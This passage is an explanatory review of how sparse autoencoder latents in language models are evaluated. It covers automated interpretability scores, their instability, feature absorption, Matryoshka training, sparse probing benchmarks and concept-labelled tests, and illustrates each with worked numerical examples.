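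Take a latent with the description "bodies of water" and the sentence "The ferry crossed the river before dawn". Suppose the scorer predicts a strength of 2 for "ferry", 8 for "river" and 0 for the other five words, while the latent fires only on "river", at strength 3. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is 0.97, even though both nonzero predictions are wrong, because correlation compares only the pattern of highs and lows.

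Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in it, so the right answer for the ferry sentence is yes. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the description. If "dawn" is marked in the ferry sentence, the right answer is no.

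Puri and colleagues' purity score instead begins with a scorer rating whether each passage expresses the described concept. The researchers discard the unclear cases and sort the remaining passages by how strongly the latent fires on each. At each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. Suppose the concept is water and five passages, from strongest to weakest, are about water, water, tax, water and football. The shares at the three water passages are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so purity is 0.92. If the latent fired just as strongly on telephone numbers as on water, passages with telephone numbers would rank near the top and lower the score.

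A description can do well on one score and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues cite a latent described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked, but it couldn't tell which passages fire the latent because so many contain one. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict exactly which parts of each address fire the latent. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

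People also rated 81 of the descriptions against 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to accurate. The automated scores correlated moderately with these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The median latent in a trained SAE scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Some latents score low because their effect on the model's output is easier to describe than the texts that activate them. High scores also have limits, since SAEs for untrained networks can produce them too.

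### Latents compared with neurons

Simulation provided the first large-scale evidence in favour of SAEs. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents per layer with the same number of directions from other sources: single positions of the hidden state, random directions, principal component analysis (the directions along which hidden states vary most) and independent component analysis (directions that are as statistically independent as possible). The latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis had caught up, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that latents there are harder to describe from their inputs.

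The advantage was also relative, and some latents still scored poorly. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third, for words beginning with W, scored 0.55. The second was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and that description was worse than useless for predicting where the latent fires.

Bricken and colleagues first had one of the researchers rate latents and neurons by hand. They divided each one's range of activation strengths into 11 equal intervals, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have just one if a reader looks only at its strongest examples. The researcher rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing whether each interval came from a latent or a neuron. The score reflected how specific the explanation was, how confident the rater was in it, and how well it fitted both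 the inputs and the tokens that the latent or neuron makes more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median interval for latents scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The rater belonged to the research team, and the language model had only one layer. The team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, which never or almost never fired. But the rater was blinded, and these limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0 and 12. The latents fitted their explanations less well when they fired weakly. Bricken and colleagues thought this might mean that some latents point slightly away from the right direction.

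A larger automated comparison supported the human ratings. In one test, Claude was given a description based on the inputs that activate a latent or neuron and had to predict which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is more persuasive than another test on inputs because the explainer wrote the description without access to the latent's effect on the output.

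Later comparisons on larger models are less one-sided. Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored well above neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 latents with 1,000 neurons from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The latents had higher average purity, 0.69 against 0.61, but lower clarity, 0.57 against 0.67. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the latent or neuron more strongly than ordinary texts do.

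A description can have high purity but low clarity. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a unit responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but the explainer described it only as "belt". Purity is high because the passages that activate the unit contain the word "belt", while clarity is low because new sentences about leather belts don't activate it. Latents tend to be more specific than neurons, so their descriptions have to be more exact. Researchers have also found better ways to describe neurons since these comparisons, including in 2026.

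### Rare latents and false matches

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. The proportions are far from equal in ordinary text, which changes what a score means.

Suppose a scorer given a latent's description accepts 80% of the texts that fire the latent and 20% of the texts that don't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80. If 100 texts out of 100,000 fire the latent, the scorer accepts 80 of them and 19,980 of the other 99,900, so only about 0.4% of the 20,060 texts it accepts fire the latent. For at least half of the accepted texts to fire the latent, it could wrongly accept at most 80 of the 99,900, an error rate of about 0.08% instead of 20%.

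The proportions in the example are realistic, since Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text. The result looks less damaging if we start from the latent, because the description fits 80% of the texts that activate it. But the description also fits 20% of all other texts, so we learn little from it about what distinguishes this latent.

Random non-firing passages also make the test too easy. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a random sample of 100 other passages may not contain "stop", in which case the scorer makes no mistakes. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing with near misses, such as passages that fire latents with similar directions. They cite work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could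 not distinguish between similar latents.

Stricter tests have produced much worse results. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all the texts that its description picks out, and on no others. GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates, even among the most confident ones. The test covered neurons rather than latents, but early work on SAEs wrote and scored descriptions the same way. Puri and colleagues later took a set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These scored only marginally better on clarity than the full set, and worse on purity.

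### Whether similar texts fire the latent

Readers will expect a latent named "harmful requests" to fire on harmful requests in general. They can't confirm this by looking only at passages where it fires, because those passages exclude any harmful requests it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the expectation directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that fire a given latent and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that fire it. They left out the latent's description because including it in early trials made the new passages less likely to fire the latent. They think this happened because many descriptions were too general.

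They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents from the first Gemma Scope release. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on the usual automated interpretability measure, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages they should have fired on, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

The failures could have come from poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini, so people compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples. They did not know which passages were new and which had fired the latent. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that do fire the latent. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents.

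The 6% figure is probably too favourable for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues could only test latents that fired often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens and that still fired on shortened versions of those examples. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled, 2,061 met both conditions. The others fire less often or depend on more context, and their sensitivity is unknown. Absorption, as in the "snake" example, is one known cause of low sensitivity.

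Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested. Puri and colleagues saw the same trend in clarity, which dropped from 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 latents to 0.46 for one with 65,000. Yet Paulo and colleagues report that SAEs with more latents score higher. Both findings can be right if wider SAEs have more specific latents. Passages that activate a specific latent are easy to tell apart from random text, which raises detection scores, but a newly written passage is less likely to activate it.

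### Rating latents without descriptions

A description can score badly because the latent is incoherent or because the explainer failed to describe it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this ambiguity with a test that needs no description. It adapts the word intrusion test previously used on word vectors. The rater sees five short passages with some tokens marked and has to find the intruder. Four passages activate the latent at similar strengths, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

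Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the top tenth of the latent's activation strengths. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30%, not much better than guessing, on one in seven. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) extended the human test to 105 latents and reported 64% accuracy.

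Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for individual latents correlated with the human scores at about 0.85 in the first version and 0.83 in the second. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. Claude's scores correlated more strongly with human scores than fuzzing or detection scores did, which is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a human rater on this task. The evidence would be stronger if the human raters had not also designed the test.

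The latents' scores are harder to interpret, because the intruder is usually easy to spot. A passage about tax law stands out among four about rivers, and it would stand out just as much if the latent fired only for rivers in Asia or missed half of all rivers. The marks in the intruder fall on random tokens, so if the latent always fires on the same word, the marks alone identify the intruder. A high score does show that the passages that activate the latent have something in common, even if no explainer has put it into words.

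Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the test to find out whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activated the latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. If a latent only indicated whether one concept was present, weak and strong examples would look alike and the rater could only guess. When a very weak example was placed among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. It never did better than guessing when a strong example was placed among weak ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not on-off indicators of a single concept, which fits Quirke and colleagues' evidence that strengths carry information. However, Paulo and Belrose found no clear sign that strength measures the degree of a concept.

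### How stable the scores are

Researchers use interpretability scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another, but this works only if the scores depend mainly on the latents. To check this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the text collection, the random sample of passages, the explainer or the wording of the description.

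The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score in every run. A value near 0 means a latent's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next (estimates can fall slightly below 0). The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

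| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The most troubling result is how much the scores depended on the sample of passages. Two random samples from the same text collection should give a latent roughly the same score, but for simulation and purity the scores were unrelated. On every score except fuzzing, the ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Paraphrasing could also change a latent's fuzzing score considerably.

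It is reasonable for scores to depend somewhat on the text collection. A latent for program code may look incoherent on Wikipedia, which contains little code. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

SAE design affected the scores much less than the choice of text did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50%. Differences between designs also depended on which score was used. Matryoshka and standard SAEs for Pythia-160M differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

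Averages over many latents are more reliable than this may suggest, because much of the noise in individual scores cancels out. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, although average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only about 320,000 tokens from each collection, compared with the 10 million in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, and more text would probably make the scores steadier. The study covered one layer per model and used a single scorer, so it may have missed other sources of variation.

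A comparison within one paper can therefore still be informative if it uses the same pipeline for every SAE and averages over many latents, preferably with several samples of passages. Comparing numbers from different papers is much riskier. When Puri and colleagues tested a single Gemma Scope SAE, descriptions from the public website Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43, and the team's own averaged 0.57. This 0.14 difference comes entirely from the descriptions, and it is larger than the 0.10 difference they found between latents and neurons.

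Papers that measure how well a language model predicts activations don't always calculate the score in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues tested simulation on a mixture of passages with the strongest activations and random passages, while Bricken and colleagues included passages from across the range of activation strengths, so their scores are not comparable.

Van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of samples, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their results matter most for researchers who use scores to choose individual latents to study closely, since a new sample of passages could change which ones they choose.

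### Dominant latents and duplicated directions

An average score gives every latent equal weight, although a few latents contribute much more to the translation than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a latent's dominance as its share of the total strength of all active latents, averaged over inputs. The paper covers SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total strength on an input, and in some SAEs they supply over 30%. A misleading name for one of these latents would affect many translations.

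Zhang and Wang tested the dominant latents with a ranking task. The scorer receives a description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and must order the passages by activation strength. Guessing succeeds about 17% of the time, since there are six possible orders. Unlike detection, the task can expose a description that fits the moderate activations better than the strong ones. For all 80 artificial latents in a check, the correct description got a higher ranking score than one that swapped the high and middle levels. It got a higher yes-or-no score for at most 22 of them.

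Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer found the exact order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁷). On average, it persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, matched latents by how often they fire, and swapped the explainer and scorer.

The difference is small, though. A gap of 2.3 percentage points means one more wrong answer in about 43 questions. It equals 0.28 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention, and in about a third of the SAEs the dominant latents did at least as well as the others. The p-value is tiny mainly because the number of SAEs is large. The gap was 5.9 points for BatchTopK, 5.1 for TopK and 1.1 for ReLU, with no significant difference for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

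Zhang and Wang conclude that some SAEs only appear monosemantic, because their most dominant latents still mix concepts. The ranking results alone only weakly support this, because a scorer can also get the order wrong when a latent responds to a single concept but its activation strength does not follow the concept's degree. Paulo and Belrose's tests suggest that such latents are common. Zhang and Wang also have some independent support from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where dominant latents were less likely to respond to only one known concept.

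They found a larger effect when they looked for duplicated directions. They counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Directions 45 degrees apart are far from identical, but they are much closer than random directions, which would be almost perpendicular in a space of this size.

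Some redundant pairs fit a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. Two latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but their encoder rows differ, so each fires in its own set of contexts. For example, an SAE might split colour between two latents that fire in different grammatical settings. The usual measurements would not reveal the problem. Only one latent fires at a time, so L0 stays low. Both fire often enough to count as live, and the reconstruction does not suffer.

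In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires mainly on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The cosine similarity was 0.21 between their encoder rows and 0.74 between their decoder directions. Adding either direction to the hidden state made the same next word more likely. Of all pairs of latents with similar directions, about 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as expected under sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

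The standard pipeline would give the two latents different names, "definite articles" and "possessives", because it uses only the texts that activate them. Both names might score well, yet a reader couldn't tell from the names or scores that the latents add almost the same thing to the hidden state.

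## Tests against concepts that people have labelled

Researchers can also test an SAE by starting from a concept that people have already labelled and looking for a latent that matches it. When people or language models rate a latent, they instead start from the texts that activate it and try to say what those texts have in common. To test for a concept such as rivers, researchers take texts that people have labelled as mentioning a river or not, run them through the language model and the SAE, and compare each latent's activity with the labels. Because the SAE is trained without the labels, a close match is evidence that it picked out the concept without help.

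A latent can match a concept poorly by firing where the concept is absent or by failing to fire where it is present. Suppose 1,000 sentences in a collection mention a river, and a latent fires on 800 sentences, 720 of which mention one. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 720/800 = 90%. Its recall, the share of river sentences on which it fires, is 720/1,000 = 72%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80. Reading the passages on which the latent fires can reveal low precision but not low recall. Labelled texts are the most direct way to find the river sentences it misses.

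### Sparse probing

A concept may correspond to one latent, several or none. Sparse probing, which was first used on neurons, helps to tell these cases apart. Researchers compute each latent's average strength on texts with the concept and on texts without it. They keep the k latents whose averages differ most and train a simple classifier on only those latents' strengths. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single latent captures most of the concept.

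If a classifier does much better with two latents (k = 2) than with one (k = 1), the SAE has probably split the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for tokens that begin with a capital L. A classifier for "starts with L" did clearly better with both latents than with one. This feature splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to recognise and some readers may prefer the finer division.

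Sparse probing is more lenient than the F1 score of a latent's firing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that the classifier can learn its own threshold, so a latent that fires weakly on unrelated texts can still score well. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, sparse probing averaged 76% accuracy over 113 labelled tasks with one latent and 80% with five. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will match a label by chance.

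### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs had between 4,000 and 65,000 latents and were trained on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Two of the measures are already familiar, loss recovered and automated interpretability (scored with a detection test). Of the other six, sparse probing measures how well one, two or five latents identify a labelled concept, and absorption measures how often a specific latent activates in place of a general one. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents makes the model fail questions on one subject while it keeps its other knowledge. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether setting a few latents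 to zero corrects a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as a person's profession and gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether setting one concept's latents to zero harms only the classifier for that concept.

The main finding is that SAEs that reconstruct hidden states better at a given L0 do not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores. Adding latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design. It also made absorption worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

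Two of these measures, SCR and TPP, have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training and found that, with 500 latents set to zero, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Without SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on the other three measures, which still support the main finding because the difference in absorption is so large.

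Sparse probing on 113 tasks was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. SAEBench originally used only five datasets. With those five, two SAEs have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points in one-latent accuracy before a single comparison means much, whereas 0.4 points is enough with 113 tasks. Even so, sparse probing is much less useful for choosing between two good SAEs than for identifying a bad one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a different way to learn a dictionary, and its scores on the same 113 tasks mostly differ only marginally from those of the strongest SAEs.

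### Latents compared with ordinary probes

The 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether latents help detect concepts. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the hidden state at the last token, using five methods that ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. They also trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes.

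They expected latents to help most when the training data are poor, because a probe that selects from ready-made concepts should need fewer examples than one that has to learn the right direction from scratch.

To make the comparison fair, the team imitated a practitioner who can choose among several methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random example of the concept above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone.

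Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples have the concept | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks with, for example, translated prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

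Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak comparison may explain it. In their tests, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. The SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

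These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers than against treating latents as concepts. An ordinary probe uses the whole hidden state, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and is trained on labels for the exact concept being tested. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's own features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

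The team's tests of individual latents bear more directly on translation into human concepts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent stands for an English expression rather than for living rooms, which English passages alone could not have shown.

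The team also had GPT-4o describe the best latent for each task. Some descriptions fitted. For example, the best latent for whether a historical figure was male fires on references to women, which separates the two groups just as well. Other descriptions were wrong, such as "names of researchers and scientific authors" for a latent with an AUC of 0.989 on places in Italy. Sometimes the latent itself was spurious. The best one for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUC of 0.78, fires on strings of numbers. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent stands for the labelled concept, because it may stand for something that only correlates with that concept in the dataset.

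Sometimes the labels are wrong. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammaticality judgements. Many of the mismatched sentences were labelled grammatical but turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the dataset's error rate at 25%. In another dataset, of human and AI writing, the latent that best distinguished the two fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe led the researchers to the same problems in both datasets, so the SAE was not needed. However, the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe was trained on the wrong labels, while the labels were used only to select the latent.

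### Feature absorption

Low recall results partly from the training objective. Chanin and colleagues showed this with a task whose labels come from spelling. They gave a language model a few words with their first letters and had it give the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained an ordinary probe on the hidden state at that word and found the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. No Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

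One latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S. Removing it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first took the S component out of its direction.

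Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is the same fault as in the "snake" example, and a small calculation shows why training produces it. Suppose 1,000 tokens begin with S and 150 of them are "short". Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, with s representing "starts with S" and t representing "short". If we ignore everything else in the hidden state, it is s at 850 tokens and s + t at the other 150.

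1. An SAE with the directions s and t reconstructs every state exactly. It needs one active latent at 850 tokens and two at 150, which makes 1,150 activations.
2. An SAE with the directions s and s + t is also exact, and it needs only one active latent at each token, or 1,000 activations.
3. For this to work, the S latent has to stay off at "short". An encoder row of s − t achieves that: the reading is 1 for the state s and 1 − 1 = 0 for the state s + t.
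4. Sparsity therefore favours the second SAE, which saves one active latent at every "short". The original penalty on total strength favours it too. With directions of length 1, the total strength at "short" falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.
5. The S latent now fires on 850 of the 1,000 tokens. Its precision is still 100%, but its recall is 85%.

The saving exists only because "short" always begins with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in the second case. Human concepts often form such hierarchies. For example, the Danube is a body of water, but a "body of water" latent could miss it if the SAE has a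 separate latent for the Danube.

The team counted a token as a case of absorption when the main latents for a letter were all inactive, the ordinary probe still detected the letter, and another latent that pointed partly in the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They divided the number of these tokens by the number the probe got right. In the worked example, with a perfect probe, the rate would be 150/1,000 = 15%. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the S direction or the main latent fires weakly.

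### What Matryoshka training changes

Matryoshka training penalizes absorption. Suppose the S latent belongs to the smallest of the nested sets and the "short" latent does not. If the S latent is inactive at "short", the smallest set reconstructs nothing of the state s + t, and its squared error is 2. If the S latent is active, the error is only 1. The extra error from leaving it inactive offsets the benefit of having one fewer active latent. When the S latent covers the direction s, the "short" latent can point along t alone.

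Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) obtained the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs also needed only one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK SAEs. In a small model trained on children's stories, they followed a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, it fired on all of these words. In one with 1,000 latents, Lily and Sue had their own latents and the general latent no longer fired on those names. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents as well as a general one that still fired on the names. Training on Gemma-2-2B took about 50% longer because of the nested reconstructions.

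General latents can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is cheaper. Let a text mention k kinds of fruit, each with a direction made up of a shared fruit direction and a part of its own with length α. Let λ be the cost of each active latent. Separate latents for the k fruits leave no error and cost λk. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

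λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five. Zhang and colleagues argue, less rigorously, that Matryoshka training lowers it to α², here 0.25, because the general latent is already present and each specific one must bring enough benefit to outweigh its own penalty. If they are right, nested training protects general concepts partly by disfavouring specific ones.

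*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption by disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and *C²R* (2026) reduced it by adding a loss term that rewards using the same latents consistently across a batch.

### How well latents separate concepts

If a latent fires weakly for one concept and strongly for another, its strength may still indicate which concept is present. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compared whole distributions of strengths. For each latent, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much the distribution differs between labelled classes of text. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They averaged it over all latents to get the separability score,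 and computed the same score for neurons, their term for the single positions of the hidden state.

The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

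Fereidouni and colleagues also took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech and checked how much these sets overlapped. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of the top neurons, compared with 18% of the top latents in the smaller SAE.

Both comparisons favour latents, but the separability score exaggerates the difference. By definition, a latent that is active for only one class scores 1, so a latent that fired on a single text in the whole dataset would score 1 whatever it stands for. Rare latents are common in SAEs, especially wide ones, while most positions of the hidden state are active on every token. Single positions are also a weak baseline, because if concepts are directions, there is no reason to expect single positions to line up with them. The overlap figures avoid the problem with rare latents, but they still show nearly a fifth of the top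 latents shared by all four parts of speech.

### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, as the latent for Obama-era headlines did. Researchers can rule this out by changing only the labelled concept in the input. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, for labelled photographs. Some photographs showed birds, with labels for details such as colour and pattern, and others showed everyday scenes, with labels for the objects in them.

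They first matched each label with up to three latents, because an SAE may split a concept across several. They chose the latents one at a time, each time adding the one that best covered the images still missing. Suppose 100 photographs show a bird with a spotted breast. If one latent fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, its F1 is 0.75. Adding a second latent that fires on another 30, plus five photographs of other birds, raises the F1 of the pair to 0.92. In the experiments, such groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. Larger SAEs have more latents that could match a label by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

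Then they used an image editor to make pairs of images. In one pair, the same bird has a plain breast in one image and a spotted breast in the other. In another pair, an umbrella has been removed from a street scene. If the latents matched to spots do stand for spots, they should switch on when the spots appear. The score is the net share of pairs in which the latents for the added attribute switch on, plus the net share in which the latents for the removed attribute switch off. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

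The match with the labels and the response to the edits did not always change together as the SAEs grew. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the match levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents, and in most designs the response declined in larger SAEs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best, but there were exceptions. Matryoshka SAEs did best on the scenes at 2,048 latents, although their scores were lower overall, and JumpReLU SAEs declined only at 4,096, the largest size tested. In all designs, the latents matched the bird labels far less well than ordinary probes did, so the SAEs recovered only part of the attribute information as separate latents.

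### Concepts without labels

The best number of latents in the vision experiments depends on the labels as well as on the SAE. If a large SAE had one latent for spots on young birds and others for spots on old ones, no single latent would match "spotted breast", and the score would fall even if every latent were coherent. Klotz and colleagues accept that the quality and level of detail of the annotations limit what they can measure.

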